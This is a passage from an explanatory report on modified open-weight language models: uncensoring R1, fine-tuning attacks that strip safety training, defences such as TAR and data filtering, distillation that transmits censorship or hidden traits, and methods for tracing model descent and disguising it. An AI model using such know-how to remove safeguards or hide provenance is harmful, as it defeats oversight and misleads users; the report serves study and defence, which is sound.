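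Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues tested both claims in *R1dacted* (2025). They collected 10,030 English questions that R1 censored but three models from OpenAI and Meta treated as safe. R1-1776 censored none of them, so Perplexity had achieved its main aim. For 600 of the questions, the researchers also got answers from the original R1 by getting around its censorship, then asked two OpenAI models whether R1's or R1-1776's answers were more accurate. One chose R1's in 58 percent of cases and the other in 62.5 percent. In one example, R1-1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests.

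This suggests that the extra training made the model somewhat less accurate, but the evidence isn't strong. The judges had to pick one answer from each pair, so the percentages don't show how many answers were wrong. The researchers were also comparing Perplexity's model with a method of their own. To settle the question, people who know Chinese history would have to check each claim.

In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found a fault that Perplexity had missed in a smaller R1-1776 with 70 billion weights. Perplexity had made this version by modifying a DeepSeek model, which DeepSeek had built on Meta's Llama. The model refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics when compressed to 8 bits per weight, but none of those ten at full precision.

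A likely explanation is that fine-tuning had moved many weights only slightly. If a weight goes from 0.500 to 0.503 and compression then rounds it to the nearest hundredth, the change is lost. An engineer at Perplexity confirmed that the company had evaluated the full-precision model but was serving the compressed one to customers. Perplexity fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. For about seven weeks after the first release, it may therefore have been selling a model that still had the behaviour it had tried to remove.

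Many people welcomed Perplexity's change, but it relied on the same freedom that lets others remove safety training. DeepSeek could not prevent the change or correct mistakes in the result. Perplexity likewise cannot prevent changes or correct mistakes in models that others make from R1-1776. Its page lists 11 fine-tuned models, 12 compressed versions, a merge and an adapter.

### What the weights don't tell a new team

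A team that receives only the weights can measure what a model does, but it may not learn what the previous team knew about it. Suppose the medical model sometimes confuses two drugs with similar names. Its developers couldn't fix this in training, so they added a sentence to the system prompt that tells the model to ask what the drug is for. The hospital software company later shortens the prompt to save money and removes the sentence because it looks unnecessary. The model starts confusing the drugs again, and the company doesn't have the test that would have caught the problem because it was on a server the start-up has shut down.

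The new team needs the old tests as well as their results. A score of 94 percent on a drug safety test is of little use without the questions. The team also needs to know what the developers tried and abandoned, or it may spend months on a repair that the developers already knew would make something else worse.

Published models often come with little of this information. Casper and colleagues examined what developers wrote about the ten most-downloaded families of language models released in 2025, counting one per organisation. Six of the developers mentioned choosing training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. Only OpenAI reported testing what happens when someone fine-tunes its model, gpt-oss, for harm. None described training the model to resist such changes. The developers may have done more than they reported, but a stranger who downloads the files can't benefit from unpublished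 work.

Successors can also withhold details about their training data. The Decoder reports that Perplexity didn't disclose the sources of the answers it used to train R1-1776. A user asked on Hugging Face whether the company would publish the data (Jefeng, in *Are you considering open-sourcing the training data?*), and a copy of the page from the following day shows no reply. Without the data, outsiders can't tell whether the false statement about Qin Yongmin came from Perplexity's examples or from the model's own errors.

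Fixes to the original model do not automatically reach models built from it. If the original developer finds a fault and publishes version 1.1, every model made from version 1.0 keeps the fault. A successor team that has saved its training data and settings can repeat its fine-tuning on the new version. A team that used LoRA can try attaching its old add-on to the new weights, but the add-on was trained for the old weights and may no longer work well. A team that has lost its training data may have to choose between the fix and its own improvements.

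The developer could at least tell people about the fault if it knew who they were. Unlike a company that sells licences, a company that publishes weights has a download count rather than a list of customers. A person who downloads a merged model may not know which original models it came from. A public notice, such as a developer can issue after a failed recall, helps only successors that have recorded which models they started from.

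### Can a developer make its model resist changes?

Some researchers have tried to build models whose safeguards survive fine-tuning. The best-known early attempt is TAR, which Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024. During safety training, TAR repeatedly simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model, then adjusts the weights to make the attack less effective. The safeguards may still fail against attacks that differ from the simulated ones.

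Developers of defences against fine-tuning often report that their models resist thousands of steps, each of which adjusts the weights after a batch of examples. But Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attack these models, the best defences last only several hundred steps.

Hossain and colleagues tested the TAR model that its creators had published. Under attack, its worst score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, a modest improvement. But before any attack, it answered about 18 percent of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with 45 percent for the undefended model and roughly 10 percent for guessing. Part of the drop came from ignoring the required answer format, but most came from wrong answers.

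They also applied seven defences, including TAR, to three models and attacked the results. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some did better against a weaker attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2 percent of the examples were harmful. A defence called Booster, with carefully chosen settings, cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence might protect a company that has overlooked a few bad examples in its data, but it wouldn't stop someone determined to remove the safeguards.

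Filtering the original training data works better, because it is meant to keep the model from learning dangerous material in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Software searched the training text for terms linked to biological threats. For some of the data, a second program then checked the flagged documents and kept those that seemed harmless. The strictest filter removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

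The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models still resisted this training after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text, about as much as 2,500 novels. That is more than ten times what the best earlier defences withstood in their comparison. The researchers used multiple-choice and similar questions as a proxy for dangerous expertise, so the result doesn't directly show how much either kind of model would help a real attacker.

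The defence failed when the researchers gave the model the missing facts. A filtered model could still use information from a document in its prompt or from a search tool. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, helped against this. But none of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

A later paper, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), describes a more precise form of filtering that removes individual words or fragments instead of whole documents. In the largest models tested, which had 1.8 billion weights, an attacker needed 13 times as much text to restore the missing knowledge as with a leading "unlearning" method, which tries to remove knowledge after training. This advantage grew with model size, but larger models also needed less text to recover the knowledge,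 measured as a share of their original training.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that removing virus data from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences made them worse at viral proteins but not at others. The models ranged from 8 million to 3 billion weights, and the larger ones tended to lose more. *DETER* (2026) instead explores suppressing what a model learns about a topic during its original training, in order to make that topic harder to teach later.

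Fine-tuning can still be cheap even when it costs more than before. The protein study cites four fine-tuning runs from another paper that together took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which would cost about $100 at an illustrative $3 per processor-hour. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. An attacker may have more trouble finding suitable training text and knowing how to use it, but nobody has established how much of an obstacle that is.

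Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can remove knowledge of a whole scientific field, but does little to prevent simple tendencies such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests. One attempt to apply it to gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering is hardest to use when the same knowledge has both good and bad uses. Removing knowledge of viruses makes a model safer to publish but useless to a vaccine laboratory, and a model must be able to find software flaws to help repair them.

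A developer would also have to choose carefully what to make permanent. If DeepSeek had been able to make R1 fully resistant to changes, Perplexity couldn't have removed the model's censorship, and a hospital couldn't correct a dangerous medical error in it. Removing a narrow body of hazardous knowledge is easier to justify than locking the model's behaviour as a whole, because successors can still change almost everything else.

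### Distillation: passing on behaviour without the weights

None of these defences prevents distillation, because training a new model on the original's answers does not require the original's weights. The two models may have different sizes and architectures, so comparing their weights may not reveal that one was trained on the other's answers.

DeepSeek itself used distillation to train six smaller models on about 800,000 examples it had produced with R1. These models started from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama and had 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights. DeepSeek reported that they performed comparably to much larger models on mathematics and programming tests.

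In one test, much of R1's censorship didn't carry over. Naseh and colleagues put their 10,030 questions to all six models and found censorship in only 0.15 to 0.30 percent of the answers. But in a test by Rager and colleagues, the 70-billion-weight model refused questions on a wide range of Chinese political topics. The two groups used different questions and ways of counting refusals, and may have run the model differently.

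Naseh and colleagues then tested how easily distillation can pass on a behaviour. They trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and it also began to censor other political topics. Its scores on mathematics and science tests hardly changed, so someone who checked only those scores would have had no reason to suspect a change.

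The same experiment suggests why safeguards often disappear in distillation. A student model learns what its examples demonstrate. If someone collects a million of the original model's answers about programming and none in which it declines a dangerous request, the student gets no practice at refusing. A careful team can include refusals, but someone distilling a competitor's model without permission may prefer to leave them out.

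Some traits can pass from one model to another through training data that doesn't seem to contain them. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists containing only numbers. They then trained a second copy of the same original model on those lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose owls about 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent afterwards. The effect largely vanished when the two models came from different originals.

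## How to show that one model descends from another

Suppose the hospital software company suspects that a competitor's medical model is a modified copy of its own. The two models are bound to resemble each other, because both learned English and medicine from many of the same texts. The company has to show that they are more alike than they would be without copying.

Most tests look for copied weights rather than copied behaviour. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) calls two models independent if their training started from separate sets of random weights. A distilled model that started from its own random weights therefore counts as independent, even if it learned everything from another model's answers. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) also counts two models as related if they had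 the same random starting weights and unrelated if they didn't, however much training data they share.

### What it means to rank first out of 100

The company could start by measuring how often the suspect and its own model choose the same next word. It then does the same with the suspect and 99 control models that have no connection to either. A rank-based p-value is

p = (1 + number of controls at least as similar to the suspect) ÷ (number of controls + 1).

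If the company's model is more similar to the suspect than all 99 controls are, p = 1 ÷ 100 = 0.01. This means that if the company's model were also unrelated to the suspect, it would come first by luck once in 100 tests.

If a test wrongly flags 1 percent of models that aren't copies, a competitor whose model is flagged can have a much higher than 1 percent chance of being innocent. Suppose the company tests 1,000 models, of which ten are copies. The test might catch all ten, but it would also flag about ten of the other 990, so about half of the flagged models would not be copies.

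The result also depends on the controls. If they are all general chatbots, the company's model may rank as most similar to the suspect just because both are medical. Both companies may also have started from the same open-weight model, in which case their models would be similar even though neither company copied the other. Similarity doesn't show who copied whom, so the competitor could accuse the company of copying. Dated records and file hashes would have to show which model came first. With 99 controls, the p-value can't fall below 0.01, even if the two files are nearly identical.

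The company can compare the models in several ways, depending on how much access it has to the suspect.

| What it compares | What it needs from the suspect | What it must do before release |
|---|---|---|
| Secret marks | Answers to its questions | Train the marks into its own model |
| Weights | The weight files | Nothing |
| Internal activity | A copy it can run and inspect | Nothing |
| Ordinary answers | Answers to its questions | Nothing |

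### Marks placed before release

A developer can teach its model something that no other model would know. *KinGuard* (2026) describes one way to do this with private texts:

1. Write a set of private passages, and a similar control set to leave out of training.
2. Before release, train the model further on the private passages.
3. Later, give the suspect the first half of each passage from both sets and compare its continuation with the real second half.
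4. Calculate how often a private passage scores higher than a control passage. A result near 50 percent is no evidence of the mark, and a result near 100 percent is strong evidence.

In the experiments, the models were trained on the private passages 300 times. Before releasing the model, the developer could give a third party a hash of the passages, to prove later that it hadn't chosen them after seeing the suspect model's answers.

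Marks of this general kind don't always survive modification. In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, which promotes a rival method, Xu and Sheng (2026) tested two older methods that train a model to give a secret answer to a secret question. Across 48 derived models, one method got the secret answer in 52.1 percent of cases and the other in 58.3 percent. If a mark disappears about half the time, its absence can't rule out that one model descends from another.

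A watermark, in the narrower sense, marks a model's text instead of the model. While the model writes, software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens and slightly favours the green ones. If half the vocabulary is green, 200 tokens of ordinary text should contain about 100 green tokens, give or take seven. Such a text is very unlikely to contain 140 by chance. But this software is part of the inference code, so anyone with the weights can run the model without it. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) write in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* that having another model rephrase the text can also remove the pattern.

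Watermarked text may help detect distillation, which weight comparisons can't. In 2024 Tom Sander and colleagues showed that a model trained on watermarked answers picks up a faint preference for the tokens the watermark favors. They could detect this preference even when only 5 percent of the training text had a watermark.

Sometimes a model's distinctive ability works as a mark, though nobody planned it as one. Zhang and Goldstein mention a dispute over Llama3-V, an image-reading model that could recognise rare ancient Chinese characters. The developers of another model, MiniCPM, had specially taught theirs to recognise these characters. Two of Llama3-V's developers apologised in 2024 and withdrew the model.

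### Comparing the weights

Someone with both sets of weights could simply measure the distance between them, but it is hard to know what distance to expect. Zhu and colleagues solve this without any control models. Their method relies on the fact that a layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, each of which calculates one number, and their order is arbitrary. If an engineer swaps units 5 and 900 along with all their connections, the model gives exactly the same answers. The test works as follows:

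1. Measure the similarity between the known model's weights and the suspect's.
2. Make 99 copies of the known model and shuffle the hidden units of each into a different random order.
3. Measure the similarity between each shuffled copy and the suspect.
4. Calculate the p-value from the rank of the original among all 100.

Training treats all the hidden units alike, so it could just as easily have produced any of the shuffled copies. If the suspect is independent, the original order is no more likely to match it well than a shuffled one. If someone made the suspect by fine-tuning the known model, its units are still in their original order, so that order matches far better. A p-value of 0.01 from this test depends only on the assumption that training treats the units alike, so there is no choice of controls to dispute.

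A faster version avoids the limit of 0.01. For each unit of the known model, it finds the most similar unit in the suspect model, then checks whether the matched units are in the same order in both models. It combines the results from all layers into one p-value. Zhu and colleagues tested the 210 possible pairs of 21 models with the same architecture as the 7-billion-weight Llama, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. In the results they highlight, the p-values for related pairs were too small for the computer to represent. One of the models, Llemma, had received 750 billion tokens of extra training since Llama 2, more than a third of what Llama 2 itself had received.

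The researchers also checked for false alarms by training two models on the same data with the same method, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The p-values were distributed as they should be for independent models. Comparing models' next-token predictions was much less reliable. By that measure, Code Llama, which descends from Llama 2, was further from it than two unrelated models were.

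The same test linked Miqu, the model that leaked from a Mistral customer in January 2024, to Llama 2. Mistral's chief executive had already said that the company made Miqu by retraining Llama 2, so this was a useful check on the test.

A thief can defeat the simple version of the test by shuffling the units after copying the model, so the researchers built a second version. In many language models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, and the model multiplies their results. Anyone who reorders one set must reorder the other in the same way, or the model breaks. The second version matches the two models' units using each set separately, then checks whether the two matchings agree. It separated the same related pairs from the unrelated ones, and still worked after the researchers retrained any one of 32 layers from scratch. It also showed which layers Meta had used from Llama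 3.1 when pruning it to make two smaller models. But it has no mathematical guarantee, and the researchers concede that they can't list every possible disguise.

Zhang and Goldstein need much less of the model to begin with. Their method, called MDIR, compares the tables in which two models store a list of numbers for each token. It needs only the tokens that both models share, so a thief can't hide a copy just by switching to a different tokenizer. The software searches for the reordering of one table that best fits the other, and gives the fit a score t. If each token has d numbers,

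p ≈ d! × exp(−t² ÷ 2).

The factor d! corrects for having searched through all d! possible orders. When d is 4096, an exact copy scores 4096, but even a score of 245 gives a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. Comparing weights can give such strong evidence because a model has so many numbers that even a weak match across all of them is almost impossible by chance.

### Comparing internal activity

Weights can be hard to compare if the successor has changed the model's size or structure. Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, instead compares how two models respond internally to the same prompts:

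1. Give both models the same n prompts and record their internal activity at a chosen layer. This produces a table X for one model and Y for the other, each with n rows.
2. Subtract each column's average from that column.
3. Calculate CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² ÷ (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖), where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of all squared entries.
4. Compare the score with those of models known to be unrelated.

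The tables may have different numbers of columns, so the models don't need to be the same size. Suppose there are three prompts and each table holds one internal number per prompt. If X is (−1, 0, 1) and Y is (−2, 0, 2), then CKA = 4² ÷ (2 × 8) = 1, the maximum. If Y is (1, −2, 1), CKA is 0. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that reversing every sign makes no difference.

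With too few prompts, CKA can give unrelated data a high similarity score. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) filled two tables of 200 rows and 8,192 columns with unrelated random numbers and got a CKA score of 0.976. A corrected formula reduced the score to 0.001 but still gave seven unrelated models an average of 0.69. REEF, an earlier method based on CKA, treats only scores below 0.5 as a sign that models are unrelated. The same architectures with random weights averaged 0.46, which suggests that much of the similarity comes from training on similar material. One small Qwen model was closer to a separately trained Qwen model than to its own fine-tuned version.

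*ATTNDIFF* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven methods on six models fine-tuned from Llama 2 with between 5 million and 700 billion tokens. REEF gave all six a score above 0.99, while the score from a simple comparison of weights fell from 0.998 to 0.505 as the amount of training increased. REEF looks like the best choice on these results, but they are less meaningful if it also gives high scores to models unrelated to Llama 2.

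LeaFBench, a public set of models with known origins, tests both abilities. Zhang and Goldstein report these results for five methods, including their own:

| Method | What it compares | Accuracy | Related pairs found when 1% of unrelated pairs are falsely flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Corrections the model would make in training | 81.2% | 37.4% |
| REEF | Internal activity, using CKA | 89.2% | 63.4% |
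| HuRef | Products of weight tables | 99.2% | 94.3% |
| PDF | How widely weights vary in each layer | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| MDIR | Weights, after searching for a reordering | 100% | 100% |

REEF misses more than a third of the related pairs at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Even a 1 percent false-alarm rate may be too high for an accusation that could end in court.

Newer methods measure narrower kinds of activity. ATTNDIFF changes one word in a prompt, such as "never" to "always", and records how the model shifts its attention between words. With 60 such pairs, related models scored above 0.98 and unrelated families below 0.22 in the comparisons that Zhang and colleagues highlight. Tang and colleagues instead track how much each layer changes the model's internal activity.

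Xu and Sheng compare models by the difference between their internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts. Their method chose the correct ancestor for all 76 derived models they tested, but it had only six families to choose from, so a random guess would have been right about one time in six. Similarity scores stayed above 0.96 after compression and fell to between 0.67 and 0.79 after merging. A pruned Llama scored only about 0.3 against other models from its family, though unrelated models scored close to zero. Two models with their safety training removed scored about 0.5 against the original, so the evidence is weaker for the change a developer may most want to trace.

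Researchers use the words "merging" and "distillation" inconsistently, so results for both need careful reading. ATTNDIFF gave scores of about 0.79 between FuseLLM and two of its "parents". FuseLLM's developers started from the weights of Llama 2 and trained the model to imitate its other two parents, so a weight test would correctly find no copying from those two. Xu and Sheng tested one "distilled" model, which DeepSeek made by training Llama on R1's answers. It scored between 0.53 and 0.63 against most other Llama derivatives, which shows that some trace of Llama survived, but not that anyone could link the model to R1.

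### When the suspect only answers questions

For models behind an API, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, describe a test that needs only answers:

1. Choose random prompts without an obvious next word. "To be or not to" would be useless, because almost every model continues it the same way.
2. Count how often the suspect chooses the same next token as the possible parent.
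3. Count how often it agrees with each of several control models.
4. Report a parent only if it agrees with the suspect significantly more often than every control does, using stricter thresholds to allow for the number of comparisons.

Suppose the suspect agrees with the company's model on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 540. The gap is about 3.6 times the typical random error, so chance would produce a gap at least this large less than once in 5,000 tests.

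Nikolić and colleagues tested two collections with more than 600 models in total. They found 80 to 90 percent of the true cases of descent, and 5 to 10 percent of the cases they reported were false. In the larger collection, 383 of 531 models were derived from others, and the share of false reports would rise in a collection where fewer were. The models had at most 4 billion weights, far fewer than the most valuable models have.

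API settings can also confuse a comparison. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DISTDNA*, found that lowering the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into each choice of token, from 1.0 to 0.8 could change a model's answers more than switching to another model from the same family. They collected several answers to each prompt and compared the whole range. With 80 answers from each suspect model, they picked the right model out of 115 about 81 percent of the time, or 90 percent with a trained classifier. The right model was always on the list, so this doesn't show how often they would wrongly match a model that wasn't on it.

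### Disguises and false accusations

Most of these tests involve public models whose makers had no reason to hide their origin. Zhang and Goldstein say that nobody had disguised the internal weights of any model in LeaFBench, so a perfect score there doesn't show how well a method would do against a careful thief. Nikolić and colleagues exclude competitors who know the test and alter their answers to avoid it. *Stemma* (2026), another test that needs only text from the suspect, also excludes them. The ATTNDIFF researchers tested their method against an attacker who knew it and some of their prompts, and Tang and colleagues also report tests against adaptive attacks, but both teams designed the attacks on their own methods. An open competition in which outsiders try to disguise models and others try to identify them would provide better evidence.

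*SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) showed that an accuser could cheat too, by choosing inputs that make two unrelated models look alike to HuRef. *SELF*'s own method uses only the weights, so an accuser has no inputs to manipulate. The paper also proposes giving a neutral examiner temporary access to both models. The examiner could then choose the test before seeing the results and use the same controls for both sides.

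### Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen

In July 2025, a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community claimed that Huawei had built its model Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei had presented Pangu as its own work. Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many parallel sections and uses only some of them for each token. The group alleged that Huawei had expanded Qwen into this form and trained it further.

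Yoon and colleagues based the claim on the PDF method in the LeaFBench table. For each layer, they calculated how widely the weights varied in four parts of the attention mechanism, which lets a model relate words to each other. The four resulting curves for Pangu had correlations of 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973 with Qwen's, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the 12 models they compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. The method also found strong similarities in several cases where developers openly built one model from another, including a Qwen model that Alibaba expanded into a mixture of experts.

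Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim within days. It said it hadn't built Pangu by continuing to train another company's model, and that it had trained Pangu on Huawei's own Ascend chips. It acknowledged using some open-source code and said it had followed the licences. Members of the Pangu team also replied on GitHub that the same calculation gave scores above 0.8 for other pairs of models from different companies. An anonymous person who claimed to have worked on Pangu then published an account alleging that the lab had copied models, but nobody has publicly verified the account.

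The correlation is suspicious but doesn't settle the dispute. Neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, so a close match by chance is more likely than it would be between two lists of independent numbers. Some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9, which might reflect similar training methods rather than copying. The group compared only 12 models and gave no false-alarm rate for its method. The method later found 99.2 percent of related pairs in LeaFBench with few false alarms, which strengthens the group's case but doesn't rule out an error about Pangu.

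Huawei could provide much better evidence by letting a neutral examiner inspect Pangu's early checkpoints. If Huawei trained Pangu from scratch, the weights in the first checkpoint should be close to random. If it started from Qwen, the early checkpoints should match Qwen more closely than the finished model does.

### Cursor's Composer 2 and Kimi

In March 2026, the programming tool company Cursor released a model called Composer 2 without saying that it was built on another company's model. A user soon noticed that the data returned by Cursor's service included a model name containing "kimi-k2p5", which pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

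Cursor then confirmed that it had started from an open model. Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model had gone into that base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. Co-founder Aman Sanger said it was a mistake not to mention Kimi in the announcement. Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor was using Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial arrangement.

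A label that Cursor forgot to change revealed the model's origin, and the company admitted it, so nobody needed a statistical test. If Cursor had renamed the model everywhere, outsiders could have compared only its answers, which had changed through a great deal of further training.

The case also shows that descent is weak evidence of wrongdoing. The public licence for Kimi K2.5 requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display that name prominently. Cursor didn't, but a separate commercial agreement can replace the terms of a public licence. Cursor's customers still had reason to complain, because they couldn't consider the origin of its model when choosing it.

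### Family trees on Hugging Face

Many developers say where their models come from. Hugging Face lets them name a parent model on each model's page, and researchers can use these entries to build family trees. In 2025 Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg used such records to study 1.86 million models. They found families of very different sizes, some with many generations of fine-tuning. Two models made from the same parent tended to resemble each other more than a parent and its child did, based on their descriptions and other recorded traits.

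Laufer and colleagues found that licences drifted from restrictive commercial ones to more permissive ones over successive generations of models, often against the terms of the original. Model descriptions also became shorter and relied more on templates, so a model several generations down may come with less information than its ancestor.

James Jewitt and colleagues (2025) followed the chain further, from datasets and models on Hugging Face to software on GitHub. In 35.5 percent of the steps from a model to an application, the developer dropped restrictive terms by putting the result under a permissive licence.

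Suppose a university publishes model A for research only. A hobbyist fine-tunes it into model B and labels it Apache 2.0, perhaps because that was the default in a template. A company reads the label and sells a product based on B. The hobbyist couldn't give away rights that only the university had, so the company may be breaking A's licence without knowing that A exists. The company could have checked B's ancestors only if the hobbyist had recorded them.

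The family trees depend on what developers report, so they miss models whose developers hide the origin or forget to enter it. Weight tests could fill some of the gaps, since a website that hosts the files can compare them without asking every uploader for permission. But with 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a test that wrongly flags 1 percent of unrelated models would produce thousands of false matches for every popular ancestor. The site would need much stricter thresholds and a way for developers to dispute matches.

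### What proof of descent leaves open

If the hospital software company proves that its competitor's model descends from its own, it still has to show that the competitor did something wrong. Alibaba published Qwen2.5-14B under Apache 2.0, so Huawei could lawfully have built Pangu from it if Huawei kept the required notices. The more serious allegation would be that Huawei misled people about the model's origin.

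Descent is more incriminating if the developer never released the weights, but it doesn't show who took them. A competitor might have bought the model from someone who claimed to own it, or hired a contractor who used a stolen copy. A developer that supplies several customers can put a different secret mark in each copy, so that a leaked copy can be traced to the customer that received it. Even then, the leak could have come from an employee, a hacker or the developer's own archive.

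The strongest tests also need access that a competitor is unlikely to give. In practice, an accuser can question the model through its API first, then use a suspicious result to ask a court for the weights. The judge may want other evidence, as xAI found when it couldn't connect OpenAI to the files that xAI's former employees had allegedly taken. Xu and Sheng propose a cryptographic proof that would let a company show that a fingerprint came from its private weights without revealing them. The design is still theoretical, and a dishonest company could refuse to take part, or could run the proof on a different model.

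Proof of descent also does not by itself stop anyone who has the files from running them. Casper and colleagues warn that when a model has passed through many people in several countries, it is harder to decide who is accountable for harm, and that any one of those people may have introduced the harmful behaviour. A test might show that a dangerous model came from Llama, for example, without showing which of five later developers made it dangerous. An examiner would need the versions in between to find out.

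Tracing descent can be more useful when there is no dispute. Nikolić and colleagues give the example of an organisation that finds a security or privacy problem in a base model and needs to know which of its other models inherited it. The hospital software company could compare all its models with the faulty one, starting with those that have incomplete records, and retest every match. The company can accept weaker evidence here because a false alarm leads to a few hours of testing rather than a lawsuit.

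## Who answers in law for a model that has been modified or transferred

A fingerprint may show which model another was derived from, but a patient harmed by a model's advice still needs to know which company to sue, and a regulator needs to know which one to fine. Existing AI laws mostly place duties on whoever trained a model, and some also cover a company that substantially modifies it. These laws contain much less about someone who only buys the files, or about a model whose last owner has shut down.

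### The European Union's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. The provider is the party that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. It must document the model, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The provider must then assess and reduce the dangers, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

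The Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill this gap. A modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test for such a change is

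compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model.

A modifier that crosses this threshold has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the data it added. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk.

If a modifier doesn't know how much compute went into the original model and can't estimate it, the guidelines replace the test with a fixed threshold of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for models with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for other general-purpose models. Each threshold is a third of the amount at which a model is presumed to belong to that group.

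Suppose the start-up trained the medical model's 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight for each token, this took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The hospital software company then fine-tunes the model on 10 billion tokens, which takes 4.2 × 10²¹ operations, or about 0.07 percent as many. At the illustrative processor price used earlier, this costs $7,300. To reach the one-third line, the company would need to train on 5 trillion tokens, which would cost roughly $3.6 million. But if it couldn't find out or estimate the original compute, it would reach the fallback line after only 79 billion tokens. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore make its customers legally responsible for much smaller changes.

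The same fine-tuning run would have counted under the Commission's first draft, from April 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), that draft set the threshold for ordinary general-purpose models at about 3 × 10²¹ operations, regardless of the original model's size. The company would have crossed it with 10 billion tokens. By July the Commission had made the threshold proportional to the original model's compute, which raised it about 700-fold for this model.

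The one-third rule seems not to have changed in 2026. In late April, the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page mentioned no revision. The EU amended the AI Act in July through the Digital Omnibus law, but none of the changes listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) affects modifiers of general-purpose models. (Mayer Brown gives 2026 dates for the guidelines, but the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) page dates them to 18 July 2025.) The Commission's AI Office has also answered questions about modified models. CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that duties may shift depending on how much a model is modified and who has operational control of the result.

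The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, though the AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle whether the one-third test is a correct interpretation of the Act.

### Why the line is so high, and what it misses

The European Commission wants most companies to be able to adapt existing models without taking on a provider's duties. It chose a proportion over a fixed number partly because training a large model on a given amount of text takes more compute than training a small one. A fixed threshold would therefore cover a modest change to a large model but not a thorough change to a small one. The Commission accepted that few modifications would reach the one-third threshold in 2025, and expected more to do so as companies spend more on them.

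Cursor's Composer 2 seems to be such a case. Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into the Kimi base. If so, Cursor's own training used three times as much computing as the base, which is nine times the amount at which a modifier becomes a provider. Perplexity reversed DeepSeek's political censorship with 40,000 prompts, which would have taken far less computing than that amount.

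Compute measures how much training someone did, but even a little training can make a model dangerous. Hossain and colleagues made a 70-billion-weight Llama model comply with harmful requests by training it on 64 examples. If each example was 500 tokens long, one pass through them would use about two billionths of the compute in the 15-trillion-token case. The person who did this would not become a provider under the one-third test, and the original provider may never learn of the change.

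Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, would keep the one-third compute threshold and add a risk test. They would ask every modifier to examine the likely consequences of a change. If the examination shows a major new risk, the modifier becomes a provider, however little compute it used. Fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data would usually pass, but training a model on hate speech or altering the weights to disable its refusals would not. The test also covers changes that involve no training, such as adding a system prompt that instructs the model to deceive people.

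Their proposal fits the evidence on safety better, but it is harder to apply. A small company may not know that its training data weakens refusals until it has tested the resulting model, and a compute threshold exempts the companies least able to run such tests. The company would also have an incentive to find no major risk, and a regulator can check a count of operations more easily than a company's assessment of risk.

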